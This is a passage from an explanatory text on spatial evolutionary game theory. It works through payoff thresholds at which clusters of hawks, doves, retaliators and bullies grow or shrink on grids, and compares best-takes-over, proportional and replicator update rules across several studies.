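A hawk at a corner of the 3 × 3 block has five dove neighbours and earns 5(1 + r). A hawk in the middle of a side has three and earns 3(1 + r). The dove diagonally outside a corner touches one hawk and earns 8 − r, and the doves next to it along each side touch two and earn 8 − 2r.

If r is below 3/7, both of these doves earn more than a corner hawk, so all eight outer hawks become doves again. The hawk in the centre earns nothing, but it has only hawks to copy, so it remains a hawk and the cycle repeats. In Nowak and May's game, isolated defectors spread and retreat in the same way when the temptation to defect is low.

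Between 3/7 and 1/2, the hawks at the corners still copy the dove diagonally outside. The hawks in the middle of the sides have no such dove as a neighbour, and their highest-earning neighbour is now a corner hawk, so they remain hawks for one more generation and form a cross with the centre. Each arm of the cross then borders doves that touch only one hawk, so the arms disappear as well.

When r is above 1/2, the corner hawks earn more than any neighbouring dove, so the block survives. It does not spread unless r is also above 3/5, because each dove on its border has a dove neighbour further out that touches no hawks and earns 8. Hawks can convert the border doves only when 5(1 + r) exceeds 8.

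The block then grows to 5 × 5, which puts the hawk in the middle of each side out of reach of the corners. This hawk earns 3(1 + r) and the dove facing it earns 8 − 3r, so the dove wins if r is below 5/6. In the next generation, the hawks form a 7 × 7 square with a notch two sites deep in the middle of each side. These are the first steps of the figure that Nowak and May grew from a single defector with self-play and b between 1.8 and 2.

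A random start produces many groups of hawks and doves at once, and their borders soon collide. In the range of V/C where corners advance and sides retreat, neither type can hold both a straight line and a corner, so the patterns tend to be irregular and keep changing. Tomassini and colleagues recorded fluctuations at V/C = 0.7, which is in this range.

The table shows that a small increase in V/C can turn a blinking pattern into a fixed one, or a fixed pattern into one that grows without limit. It is not a guide to the share of hawks that results from a random start, because groups that meet can behave differently from one that grows alone.

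### Adding Retaliator and Bully

Killingback and Doebeli also studied a game with four strategies. A retaliator behaves like a dove until its opponent fights, and then fights back. A bully attacks doves but yields to hawks. Both strategies go back to Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper, where an animal's next move could depend on its opponent's last one.

These descriptions leave some payoffs open. In an exercise sheet from the University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2007), students have to decide how a retaliator should play against another retaliator, and a bully against another bully, with a warning that there are several possibilities. Killingback and Doebeli used the payoffs below, with V = 2 and C = 4. Each row shows what the strategy on the left earns.

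| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a retaliator | Against a bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bully | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Two retaliators share peacefully, as do two bullies. When a bully attacks a retaliator, the retaliator fights back, the bully backs down, and the retaliator takes the whole resource.

Without bullies, Retaliator has poor prospects in a well-mixed population. The only ESS in the game of hawks, doves and retaliators is half hawks and half doves. A retaliator does as well as a dove when there are no hawks and worse when there are any, because it loses payoff in fights that a dove avoids.

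A population of retaliators can resist a few hawks, but it cannot stop doves from gradually increasing. If a share d of the population are doves and the rest are retaliators, everyone earns 1, while a rare hawk earns 2d − (1 − d) = 3d − 1. Once doves exceed two thirds of the population, a rare hawk earns more than everyone else, so hawks can invade. The hawks then harm retaliators more than doves, and the population moves towards the mix of hawks and doves.

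Bullies can invade this balanced population of half hawks and half doves. Hawks and doves each average a payoff of ½, but a bully gets nothing from the hawks and 2 from each dove, for an average of 1. If bullies replace the doves, hawks and bullies balance at half each, again with an average payoff of ½.

A retaliator also earns ½ against that mix, so whether it can invade depends on the second part of the ESS test. The mix of hawks and bullies averages −½ against a retaliator, while a retaliator earns 1 against another retaliator, so retaliators can invade. But they cannot form an ESS themselves, because doves do just as well among them. No mix of the four strategies is an ESS.

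### Why retaliators do well on a grid

Killingback and Doebeli found that Retaliator is much more successful on a grid than the classical analysis suggests. The table below, which uses their payoffs, partly explains why. It shows what happens when a single intruder is surrounded by a large area of another strategy. Each cell gives the intruder's total payoff from its eight neighbours, followed by the payoff of each neighbour.

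| Area filled with | Hawk intrudes | Dove intrudes | Retaliator intrudes | Bully intrudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | | 0 and −5 | −8 and −8 | 0 and −5 |
| Doves | 16 and 7 | | 8 and 8 | 16 and 7 |
| Retaliators | −8 and 6 | 8 and 8 | | 0 and 9 |
| Bullies | 16 and 7 | 0 and 9 | 16 and 7 | |

Under best-takes-over, an intruder with the higher number spreads to all eight neighbours, and one with the lower number disappears in the next generation. Hawks, doves and bullies can each be invaded by at least two of the other strategies. An area of retaliators resists hawks and bullies but only ties with doves.

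Retaliators also gain from having each other as neighbours. A lone retaliator among hawks earns −8, the same as the hawks around it, so it has no advantage. Two retaliators side by side each earn −6, because one of each retaliator's eight meetings is peaceful. The hawks next to them still earn −8, so the pair can spread.

This is consistent with the classical result that a dove always does at least as well as a retaliator, because the classical comparison puts both players in the same surroundings. On a grid, their surroundings differ. Hawks spread easily where there are doves, so doves often have hawks next to them, while hawks inside a group of retaliators soon disappear.

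The textbook chapter *Extension to any number of strategies* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) provides a program that reproduces the success of retaliators. It runs in NetLogo, a free environment for simulating many interacting individuals. The user enters a payoff table and the number of sites that start with each strategy. The sites then follow best-takes-over, which an earlier chapter, *Spatial interactions on a grid*, calls the "imitate the best neighbor" rule. Ties are broken at random.

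The program uses best-takes-over, except that with a small probability, which the textbook calls noise, a site ignores payoffs and picks any strategy at random. This lets a strategy return after it has died out. The user can also choose synchronous or asynchronous updating and include or exclude self-play.

The main example leaves out bullies and uses the hawk, dove and retaliator payoffs given above. The textbook first simulates a population whose members meet at random, starting with only retaliators. When noise introduces the other strategies, the retaliators tend to disappear. On the grid, they survive and make up about half the population.

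In a second grid simulation, Izquierdo and colleagues set noise to 0.05, used asynchronous updating and excluded self-play. At that noise level, about one update in sixty creates a hawk at random. Meeting a hawk instead of a peaceful neighbour lowers a retaliator's payoff from 1 to −1, but a dove's by only 1 point. Retaliators remained the most common strategy despite this larger loss. Because updating was asynchronous, the result also shows that their success does not depend on every site updating at once.

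Izquierdo and colleagues explain it through the stability of clusters. Neighbours on a grid have overlapping surroundings, so they often end up with the same strategy. Hawks easily invade clusters of doves and vice versa, but clusters of retaliators are more stable. Retaliator is the only one of the three strategies that is a best reply to itself. Izquierdo and colleagues call this only a partial explanation.

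Part of the difficulty is that hawks with plenty of doves nearby can push into a group of retaliators. With these payoffs, a hawk with d dove neighbours earns 3d − 8, while a retaliator with n peaceful neighbours (doves or retaliators) earns 2n − 8. A hawk with five dove neighbours therefore earns 7 and can displace a retaliator that has one hawk neighbour and earns 6. Once the hawks run out of doves, a hawk on a straight border with retaliators earns −8 and the retaliator opposite earns 2, so the retaliators advance.

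So the balance among the three strategies depends on how quickly hawks appear and how much of the grid the doves occupy, and the cluster argument doesn't determine either. In one of the textbook's exercises, readers enter Killingback and Doebeli's four-strategy payoffs and check whether retaliators still do well when bullies are present.

### Self-organized criticality

In *Self-organized criticality in spatial evolutionary game theory* (1998), Killingback and Doebeli returned to the complex patterns. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld had introduced self-organized criticality in physics in 1987. Many physical systems have a critical point, such as a particular temperature, at which fluctuations occur on every scale from the very small to the whole system. An experimenter normally has to adjust the temperature precisely to reach it. The reference article *Self-organized criticality* defines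 a self-organized critical system as one that moves to such a point by itself.

The usual illustration is a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. Its slope steepens until adding one more grain may move nothing, shift a few grains or start an avalanche across the whole pile. Avalanches reduce the slope when it becomes too steep and new grains build it up again, so nobody has to set it.

Physicists recognise such a state partly by power laws. Event sizes follow a power law if the frequency of events of size s is proportional to s⁻ᵃ for some constant a. If a is 2, events of twice the size are a quarter as common, whether the sizes are 10 and 20 or 1,000 and 2,000. Such events have no typical size, whereas human heights cluster around an average.

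In their 1998 paper, Killingback and Doebeli studied a family of cellular automata that are built from evolutionary games and differ in one parameter. For a range of values of this parameter, they found that the state of a site was correlated with the states of sites far away and many generations later. The statistical measures they used followed power laws. They concluded that the automata evolve to a self-organized critical state with structures on all scales of length and time.

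If this is right, the proportions of strategies can change a lot without a large external cause. A small local difference could die out within a few generations or spread across the grid. A biologist who saw the share of hawks rise and fall sharply could not conclude from this alone that the value of the resource or the cost of fighting had changed.

The family contains separate automata rather than a continuous series, so a "range of values" can cover just one of them. In the 1996 game, many values of V/C give the same automaton, so finding a power law at both 0.61 and 0.62 would count as one result. The case for criticality is stronger if the power laws hold in several different automata and develop from many different starting arrangements. On a finite grid they can hold only up to a limit, because no structure can be larger than the grid.

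Drawing on the 1998 paper, Hauert warned that a population can take an extremely long time to settle when the game's parameters are near values at which the outcome changes abruptly, especially if the rules involve chance. His own runs of 48 generations were too short to capture this. In such cases, the share of doves measured in a simulation may depend on when the researcher stops it.

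## When does a cluster of doves survive and grow?

A cluster of doves grows when the hawks around it have a dove neighbour who earns more than they do and more than any hawk they could copy instead. In the rescaled payoffs, a dove with h hawk neighbours earns 8 − hr and a hawk with k dove neighbours earns k(1 + r), where r is V/C. Unless another rule is named, the neighbour counts below assume eight neighbours, no self-play and synchronous best-takes-over updating, as in Killingback and Doebeli's 1996 game.

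Take a single dove in a large field of hawks. All eight of its neighbours are hawks, so it earns 8(1 − r). Each of those hawks meets one dove and seven hawks and earns 1 + r, while hawks further out earn nothing. The dove is the highest earner in the area if

8(1 − r) > 1 + r,

which holds when r is below 7/9, or about 0.78. All eight hawks then copy it, and one dove becomes a 3 × 3 block of nine. If r is above 7/9, the dove copies one of the hawks and disappears.

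### From nine doves to a growing square

The players in and around the 3 × 3 block earn different amounts depending on where they stand.

| Player | Dove neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dove in the centre | 8 | 8 |
| Dove in the middle of a side | 5 | 8 − 3r |
| Dove at a corner | 3 | 8 − 5r |
| Hawk facing the middle of a side | 3 | 3 + 3r |
| Hawk facing the end of a side | 2 | 2 + 2r |
| Hawk diagonally outside a corner | 1 | 1 + r |

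Since r is less than 1, every hawk here earns less than 6. The dove in the centre earns 8, and the other eight doves all have it as a neighbour, so none of the doves switches, whatever the value of r.

Each hawk along a side neighbors the middle dove of that side, which earns 8 − 3r. The best hawk that this hawk could copy earns 3 + 3r, so it becomes a dove if 8 − 3r > 3 + 3r, or r < 5/6. Each hawk diagonally outside a corner has only one dove neighbor, the corner dove, which earns 8 − 5r. The best hawk that this hawk could copy earns 2 + 2r, so it becomes a dove if 8 − 5r > 2 + 2r, or r < 6/7. When r < 5/6, both conditions hold, so all sixteen surrounding hawks become doves and the block grows to 5 × 5.

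The same comparison applies to a side of any length, so the square keeps growing by one site in every direction each generation. A single dove with r below 7/9 therefore becomes a square of (2t + 1)² doves after t generations. A well-mixed population would settle at 23 per cent doves when r = 0.77 and at about 17 per cent when r is near 5/6, but on the grid a block of doves still grows on all sides.

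Between 5/6 and 6/7, only the four hawks diagonally outside the block's corners switch to dove, and those sites revert to hawk in the next generation. This repeats while the block stays the same size. Above 6/7, nothing changes.

### Two doves can do worse than one

Other small groups of doves don't fit the pattern that the lone dove and the 3 × 3 block might suggest, in which larger groups are safer.

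| Doves in a field of hawks | They spread if r is below | If r is higher |
|---|---|---|
| One dove | 7/9 (0.78) | They disappear |
| Two doves side by side | 2/3 (0.67) | They disappear |
| A line one site wide, right across the grid | 5/9 (0.56) | They disappear |
| A band two sites wide, right across the grid | 5/6 (0.83) | They disappear |
| A 2 × 2 block | 6/7 (0.86) | They disappear |
| A 3 × 3 or larger block | 5/6 (0.83) | They keep their ground |

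Two adjacent doves earn 8 − 7r each, which is r more than a lone dove earns. But four hawks now touch both doves and earn 2 + 2r each, which is 1 + r more than a hawk beside a lone dove earns. In a long line of doves, each hawk alongside touches three doves while each dove has only two dove neighbours, so the threshold falls further, to 5/9.

A second row of doves reverses this, because each dove in the band then has five dove neighbours instead of two, while the hawks alongside still touch only three. A third row creates doves with no hawk neighbours, who earn 8 and keep the rest of the group from switching. The 2 × 2 block has no such dove, so it can disappear. It has the highest threshold in the table because no hawk outside it touches more than two of its members, but that threshold applies only to its first step, growing to 4 × 4. After that, it needs r below 5/6, like any other large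 block.

### Why a group of hawks does not protect itself

A lone hawk among doves also spreads to a 3 × 3 block. But as the previous section showed, that block shrinks again if r is below 1/2, and if r is below 3/7, it alternates between one site and nine.

The player at the centre of the hawk block earns nothing, while the player at the centre of the dove block earns 8. This difference affects how the average income of a square group changes as the group gets larger. A k × k square has 12k − 4 links to players outside it. Its members therefore average 8 − (12k − 4)r/k² if they are doves among hawks and (12k − 4)(1 + r)/k² if they are hawks among doves. At r = 0.6, the averages are as follows.

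| Size of the group | Average dove among hawks | Average hawk among doves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| 2 × 2 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 × 3 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 5 × 5 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 7.3 | 1.9 |

Doves in a cluster make up for what they lose to hawks at its edge by earning from one another. Hawks earn most when all their neighbours are doves, so each neighbour they convert reduces their income. Tomassini and colleagues explain that a dove gains a partner when it converts a neighbouring hawk, while a hawk gains an opponent when it converts a neighbouring dove. In the rescaled payoffs, the dove's income rises by r and the hawk's falls by 1 + r.

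They used this argument to explain why doves did better under proportional updating when sites updated one at a time. If all sites update together, a dove may become a hawk just as its neighbour copies it, and then neither benefits.

Players copy individuals rather than groups, so average payoffs alone don't decide which strategy spreads. A hawk at the corner of a large block of hawks has five dove neighbours, however low the payoffs of the hawks behind it. Above r = 3/5, this lets the block grow at its corners. This leaves three ranges of r.

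- Below 3/5, a block of doves among hawks grows without limit, while a single hawk among doves never gets beyond nine sites.
- Between 3/5 and 5/6, doves can grow in a field of hawks and hawks can grow in a field of doves.
- Above 5/6, only hawks can grow, though they cannot remove a 3 × 3 block of doves.

### Hauert's condition for growth

The threshold of 5/6 is a special case of a condition that Hauert gave for all games with two strategies. In the notation of his simulations, where an exploited cooperator earns S and its exploiter T, a cooperator on the straight edge of a 3 × 3 or larger cluster earns 5 + 3S and the defector facing it earns 3T. The edge advances if

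T < S + 5/3.

Substituting the Hawk-Dove payoffs T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r into the condition gives r < 5/6. In Nowak and May's game, S = 0, so the critical value of T is 5/3, as they found without self-play.

The condition also shows how much easier the Hawk-Dove game is for cooperators than the strict Prisoner's Dilemma. Let b be the benefit of cooperation and c its cost, as in the story of the two drivers in the snow. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator at the edge of the cluster earns 8b − 5.5c and the defector facing it earns 3b, so the edge advances if c is less than 10/11 of b. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector still earns 3b but the cooperator earns 5b − 8c, so c must be less than a quarter of b.

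Hauert compared the condition with his simulations and concluded, as a rule of thumb, that the fate of an isolated 3 × 3 cluster largely determines how common each strategy ends up. The rule worked best in games where an exploited cooperator does worse than a mutual defector, and in runs that began with few cooperators. When 80 per cent cooperated at the start, clusters that could survive without growing were likely to form in the first few generations, and they hid the effect of the growth condition. These static clusters lasted indefinitely under best-takes-over, but the small amount of chance in the replicator rule was enough to destroy them. In his online tutorial *2×2 games*, Hauert (2003) adds that noise in either the copying or the timing tends to narrow the range in which clusters survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

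For the Hawk-Dove game, the rule is a better guide to whether doves persist than to how many there will be. With four neighbours, Hauert's condition is that the corners of a 2 × 2 or larger cluster can grow, which requires T to be less than 2 + 2S. This holds in the Hawk-Dove game for every r below 1, yet his simulations with four neighbours generally produced fewer doves than random mixing would.

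The second generation may explain why. A 2 × 2 block of doves first converts the eight hawks directly beside it, which leaves a notch at each corner of the new shape. The hawk in a notch touches two doves and earns 2 + 2r, while each of those doves earns 4 − 2r. If r is above 1/2, the hawk earns more and stays a hawk. The cluster then grows outwards in arms with hawks between them, instead of as a solid square.

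### Starting an invasion with a few doves

Under best-takes-over, a block of doves advances evenly because all the hawks along a side switch at once. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, used eight neighbours but updated one random site at a time under the replicator rule. In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game, they placed a small square of cooperators in the middle of a grid of defectors and counted an invasion as successful if cooperators reached the edge of the grid.

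In the snowdrift game, the size of the initial square made no difference. Squares of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 15 × 15 all succeeded when r was below about 0.78 and failed when it was above. Fu and colleagues explain this threshold by comparing a single dove's payoff with its neighbours' payoffs, a calculation they take from Hauert's 2001 paper *Fundamental clusters in spatial 2×2 games*. When r is below 7/9 (about 0.78), a lone dove earns more than any of its neighbours, so it cannot switch, because players under this rule never copy a poorer player. Above 7/9, every neighbour earns more than the dove, and it eventually copies one of them.

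A 15 × 15 square of doves fails at r = 0.8, even though doves on a straight edge earn 5.6 and the hawks facing them earn only 5.4. If one of those hawks becomes a dove before the others, the edge is no longer straight. The hawks on either side of the new dove now touch four doves instead of three and earn 7.2. The new dove earns 4, and the doves on the edge behind it earn at most 6.4, so all of them may now copy a hawk. If r were below 2/3, the doves behind the new dove would still earn more than the hawks beside it.

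In Hauert's EvoLudo simulations of a broad stripe of doves near the extinction threshold, the straight boundary holds at first and doves spread in branches into hawk territory. Once the boundary is irregular, hawks get in and reduce the stripe to a skeleton. Pieces of the branches break off, and even single doves can persist.

Above 7/9 the single doves cannot survive either, and pairs do hardly any better. Tomassini and colleagues calculated when a dove in an isolated pair is more likely to become a hawk than to convert one of the hawks that touch it but not its partner. Each dove has seven hawks around it, and an average of three of them also touch its partner. With one update at a time, the dove is more likely to become a hawk when 3(9r − 6) exceeds 4(7 − 8r), that is, when r is above 46/59, or about 0.78. A large square that hawks have broken into single doves and pairs therefore dies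 out at almost the same value of r as a lone dove.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the size of the initial group mattered a great deal. Fu and colleagues found that cooperators could not invade once the cost of cooperating exceeded about 15 per cent of the benefit. Just below that limit, a large initial square of cooperators had a much better chance than a small one, and clusters needed about 60 members to survive. In the snowdrift game, even a single cooperator could survive at the limit of r = 7/9, where the cost is 87.5 per cent of the benefit.

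Successful invasions had two phases in both games. At first the patch rearranged and grew very little, while the mix of neighbours around each cooperator changed quickly. Then the mix stayed nearly constant and the front moved outwards at a steady speed, so the number of cooperators increased with the square of time. A block under best-takes-over also grows with the square of time, but it remains solid. In Fu and colleagues' study, cooperators and defectors were mixed behind the front in a pattern that depended on the game.

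### Compact clusters and branching ones

Fu and colleagues measured how compact the clusters were. They counted the cooperating and defecting neighbours of each cooperator, summed these counts over the cluster, and divided the cooperating count minus the defecting count by the total. A lone cooperator scores −1, and a long line one site wide scores −0.5 because each member has two cooperating neighbours and six defecting ones. A 3 × 3 block scores 0.11, and a 10 × 10 block scores 0.71.

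In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score always stayed above 0.5, so cooperators had at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. When the cost of cooperation was low, cooperators formed one large cluster with strands of defectors running through it. As the cost rose, this cluster broke up into separate compact ones. Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* explains that compactness gives cooperators more meetings with each other and fewer with defectors. A cooperator in this game loses by meeting a defector, so a cluster with too much edge cannot sustain itself.

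The snowdrift game produced compact clusters only when r was small. Below about 0.35, doves formed a single connected area dotted with isolated hawks. At higher values, this area split into many small branching clusters, and near 0.7 most clusters had one or two members. The score became negative at about r = 0.32, and above this value doves met hawks more often than each other. The snowdrift game could produce more than ten times as many clusters as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

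This happens because the best reply to a neighbour in this game is the opposite strategy, which works against large areas of either type. Fu and colleagues found that under their rule the grid raised the share of doves above 1 − r, the share with random mixing, only when r was below about 0.1. At higher values of r, it often lowered the share by more than a tenth of the population. So under this rule doves could invade over most of the range of r, but in most of that range they ended up rarer than with random mixing.

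When r is very small, a lone hawk in a dove area earns more than the doves around it and, under the replicator rule, eventually converts one. The two hawks then earn 7 + 7r each. If r is below 1/9, even a dove that touches both hawks earns more than this (8 − 2r), so one of the hawks soon turns back into a dove. Tomassini and colleagues point out that if sites update one at a time, the pair can shrink to either of its two sites and then grow again in any direction, so it wanders over the grid. When two pairs collide, they form a larger group, which shrinks to a single pair. After a long time very few hawks remain. If all sites update together, both hawks in a pair can turn back at once, and hawks eventually die out.

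### When growing clusters meet

The thresholds for small groups all assume that nothing else is nearby. An isolated dove block grows without limit whenever r is below 5/6, but best-takes-over usually doesn't end with doves everywhere, partly because of what happens when two growing areas of doves approach each other.

The two fronts each advance one site per generation, so the strip of hawks between them narrows by two sites. A strip of even width eventually becomes two sites wide. Each hawk in it still touches only three doves, so both rows switch to doves together and the two areas of doves merge. A strip of odd width narrows to a single line, where each hawk touches six doves and earns 6 + 6r. The doves beside the line earn 8 − 3r, so the line survives if r is above 2/9.

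When r is also above 1/3, these hawks earn more than doves further back, which earn 8. The hawks convert the doves on both sides, and the line becomes three sites wide. Each outer hawk then has three dove neighbours and becomes a dove again if r is below 5/6. The middle row stays hawks because all its neighbours are hawks, so the line keeps alternating between one and three sites wide. Nowak's pulsating networks in the Prisoner's Dilemma follow from the same count, since each defector in a line earns 6b, which exceeds 8 when b is above 4/3.

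The chance spacing between two areas of doves can thus determine whether they merge or keep a permanent line of hawks between them. The size of the grid can also matter when its opposite edges are joined. If r is below 7/9, a single dove fills a 51 × 51 grid in 25 generations. On a 50 × 50 grid, the growing square of doves leaves a one-site gap between its opposite sides in each direction, and the lines of hawks in those gaps remain if r is above 2/9. A random start contains many clusters at many distances, so some gaps an odd number of sites wide are almost certain on a grid of any size.

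Neighbouring groups of doves also interfere with each other before they touch. Suppose a column of hawks one site wide separates two lone doves in the same row. Three of those hawks touch both doves and earn 2 + 2r each, while each dove earns 8 − 8r. The doves therefore copy a hawk if r is above 3/5, although a lone dove with no other doves nearby would survive up to r = 7/9. If r is between these two values, the hawks on the doves' far sides copy the doves at the same time, so two columns of three doves replace the original two, further apart than before.

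### Whether the right clusters form at all

The counts show what a cluster will do once it exists, but how often one appears depends on the starting mixture and the first few generations. If 20 per cent of sites start as doves at random, as in half of Hauert's runs, a given 3 × 3 block has about a one in two million chance of consisting entirely of doves. Roughly one site in a thousand holds a dove with only hawks in the 5 × 5 block around it. If half the sites start as doves, the chance of a complete 3 × 3 block rises to 1 in 512, though the block will seldom have only hawks around it.

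*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) measured how often surviving clusters form in Nowak and May's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each simulation started with half cooperators on a 100 × 100 grid and used synchronous best-takes-over updating, with 1,000 runs for each value of the temptation to defect, T. A program classified the shape of every cluster of cooperators after 100 generations.

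By the payoff count, a 3 × 3 block in this game grows on its sides if T is below 5/3. It does not shrink until T reaches 8/3, where the best-placed defector's payoff of 3T equals the 8 earned by the cooperator in the centre. The simulated share of cooperators fell from 43 per cent at T = 1.60 to 21 per cent at 1.65 and about 0.02 per cent at 1.67. The few stable clusters that remained above 5/3 were all solid rectangles of at least 3 × 3, as the count predicts. But they were rare, since 0.02 per cent is an average of two cooperators on a grid of 10,000 sites, or at most one such block for every four or five runs.

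Segovia-Martin attributes the collapse to the loss of smaller and less regular clusters, which are the common ones just below 5/3, rather than to a failure of the rectangles. This explanation fits the decline between 1.60 and 1.65, where a rectangle's sides can still advance. It is less convincing for the final drop, because those sides stop advancing at exactly 5/3, and a rare block that cannot grow adds almost nothing to the total.

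The Hawk-Dove game depends less on such luck. Below r = 7/9, a single isolated dove can start a cluster, and any dove that survives after hawks take over an area is isolated in this way. Above 7/9, under best-takes-over, isolated doves disappear and only groups that are large or compact enough can survive.

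## Do doves still gain when players copy in other ways?

In 2004, Michael Doebeli and Christoph Hauert reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Doebeli's 1996 Hawk-Dove paper with Killingback. Their paper, *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, appeared in *Nature*. In most of their simulations, doves were rarer than 1 − r, the share that random mixing would produce, and at high r they died out. The payoffs were the same as in 1996, but players copied one another in a different way.

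### Hauert and Doebeli's experiment

Hauert and Doebeli used grids where each player had three, four, six or eight neighbours, and they updated sites either all together or one at a time. Their update rule, described on EvoLudo, is the version of the replicator rule in which all the neighbours compete for a site. Each neighbour who earned more than the occupant gets its own chance to take the site, equal to its lead in payoff divided by the largest possible lead. If all of them fail, the occupant stays. Otherwise one of them takes over, chosen with probability proportional to its lead.

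The dove from the first section, with V = 4 and C = 6, had two hawk neighbours who each earned 0.625 more than it did, out of a maximum possible lead of 5. Each hawk therefore has a 1 in 8 chance of taking the dove's site, and the dove becomes a hawk with probability 1 − (7/8)², or 23 per cent. The chance is only 3 per cent when a site compares itself with one random neighbour. Change is much faster when all the neighbours compete, but Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, found no qualitative difference between the results of the two versions.

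Hauert later gave figures for a 100 × 100 grid with four neighbours and one comparison at a time. Doves exceeded 1 − r, their share under random mixing, only when r was very small. At most values of r their share was lower, and above about r = 0.68 they disappeared, although at that value they would have made up 32 per cent of the population under random mixing. In a snapshot from a little below that limit, doves occupied about 20 per cent of the grid, compared with 40 per cent under random mixing.

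A lone dove gives a rough estimate of where extinction begins. With n neighbours, all hawks, it earns n(1 − r), while each of those hawks earns 1 + r. The dove is ahead if

r < (n − 1)/(n + 1),

which is 1/2 for three neighbours, 3/5 for four, 5/7 for six and 7/9 for eight. Hauert points out that the real limit is higher because larger patches last longer. With four neighbours, a pair of doves shows by how much. Each member earns 4 − 3r, and no hawk touches both of them, so the pair stays ahead of the surrounding hawks until r reaches 3/4. The observed limit of 0.68 lies between the two values.

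In the title, "inhibits" means that there is less cooperation than under random mixing. On the same four-neighbour grid, cooperators survived until the cost of cooperating exceeded about 7 per cent of the benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 81 per cent in the snowdrift game. But cooperators die out in a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma, so any survivors on a grid count as a gain. In the Hawk-Dove game, random mixing already supports some doves, and a grid can reduce their number.

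Hauert and Doebeli had also tried best-takes-over. They got the same qualitative result as Killingback and Doebeli had in 1996 but reported it only in the supplementary material, according to Tomassini and colleagues. So the two papers agree on what happens under a given rule but draw different conclusions from it about space.

### Branches instead of blocks

Hauert and Doebeli explained the loss of doves by the feature that keeps doves alive in a well-mixed population, which is that the best reply to an opponent is to do the opposite. On a grid the same holds for a whole neighbourhood. A player with k dove neighbours earns k + (8 − k)(1 − r) as a dove and k(1 + r) as a hawk. Hawk is the better choice if

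k > 8(1 − r).

At r = 0.5, a player earns more as a hawk if more than four of its eight neighbours are doves, and more as a dove if fewer than four are. A player in the middle of a solid block of doves has eight dove neighbours and would earn 12 as a hawk instead of 8 as a dove. A player near the tip of a thin branch might have only two, and would earn 5 as a dove but 3 as a hawk.

Players under these rules copy others rather than work out a best reply, so the effect is indirect. Hawks among doves and doves among hawks both earn a lot and attract imitators, which produces the branching clusters described in the previous section. Hauert attributes the overall loss of doves to the extra exploitation along their long borders.

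In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary published with the paper, Taylor and Day (2004) add this result to an older limitation. Biologists already knew that population structure can hurt cooperators as well as help them, because cooperators who live together also compete with one another for places. Taylor and Day say that the clusters change from globular to finger-like where the cost of cooperating equals the benefit, and they call this change perplexing.

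Part of the puzzle comes from treating the snowdrift game and the Prisoner's Dilemma as points on a single scale of rising cost. As the cost of clearing the snow rises, it reaches the benefit at r = 1, but under Hauert and Doebeli's rule the cooperators die out well before that. The compact clusters come from a different form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two cooperators each bear the full cost, and they exist only when that cost is low. Branching clusters therefore don't turn into compact ones as the cost passes the benefit.

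Roca and colleagues dispute the explanation itself. They argue that it implies clusters suddenly start to behave differently at the boundary between the two games, even though both games lead to full defection there in a well-mixed population. They think the contrast arose because researchers used different update rules. Nowak and May, and Killingback and Doebeli, used best-takes-over, while Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule.

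The update rule must explain the conflict between the 1996 and 2004 results, since the game was the same. But it doesn't account for the branching clusters. Fu, Nowak and Hauert later measured clusters in both games under a single rule, and still found compact ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma and branching ones in the snowdrift game over most of the range of r. The payoffs affect the shape of the clusters, and the update rule affects how much that shape harms the doves.

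### One dove under three rules

A large block of hawks in a field of doves shows how the rule matters. The hawk at a corner of the block touches five doves and earns 5 + 5r. The dove facing the next hawk along the side touches three hawks, including the one at the corner, and earns 8 − 3r. The corner hawk earns more than this dove when r is above 3/8.

Under best-takes-over, the dove remains a dove unless the corner hawk earns more than 8, because it can copy the dove behind it, which touches no hawks and earns 8. The corner hawk earns more than 8 only when r is above 3/5. When r is between 3/8 and 3/5, a dove can earn less than a neighboring hawk and never switch.

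The replicator rule removes this protection. At r = 0.5 the corner hawk earns 7.5 and the dove 6.5. The dove has a 1 in 8 chance of comparing itself with that hawk, and then copies it with probability 1/12, because the gap between their payoffs is 1 and the largest possible gap is 12. Its chance of copying the hawk is therefore 1 in 96 at each update. If it compares itself with the high-earning dove behind it, it stays a dove and faces the same risk at the next update. If nothing else changed, the dove would have about a 65 per cent chance of becoming a hawk within 100 updates.

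Hawks can also switch. A hawk in the middle of a long side of the block earns 4.5 and touches three doves that earn 6.5 each, so its chance of becoming a dove is 3/8 × 2/12, or 1 in 16. The side therefore retreats faster than the hawks advance near the corners. But the hawks switch at different times, which makes the border ragged, and this favours the hawks, as it did when Fu and colleagues' large squares of doves broke up.

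Proportional updating makes a switch much more likely. With the rescaled payoffs, the three hawks in the dove's neighbourhood have weights of 7.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and the weights of the six doves, including the dove itself, total 44. The dove becomes a hawk with probability 16.5/60.5, or 27 per cent. If it copied one of the nine players regardless of payoff, the probability would be 33 per cent. So the rule favours doves here, but chance moves the border far more than payoffs do.

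### Three rules and two timings

Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini set out in 2006 to explain why the earlier papers conflicted. They simulated all three rules with both timings on the eight-neighbour grid and on four other networks. The table compares the grid results with 1 − r.

| Update rule | When r is low | When r is high | Effect of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-takes-over | More doves, with jumps between levels | Doves keep some advantage, but it varies with the jumps | Tomassini and colleagues report an advantage for doves only with synchronous updating |
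| Proportional updating | More doves | Fewer doves | More doves with asynchronous updating |
| Replicator rule | More doves only when r is about 0.1 or less | Fewer doves, and none from about r = 0.8 | Very little |

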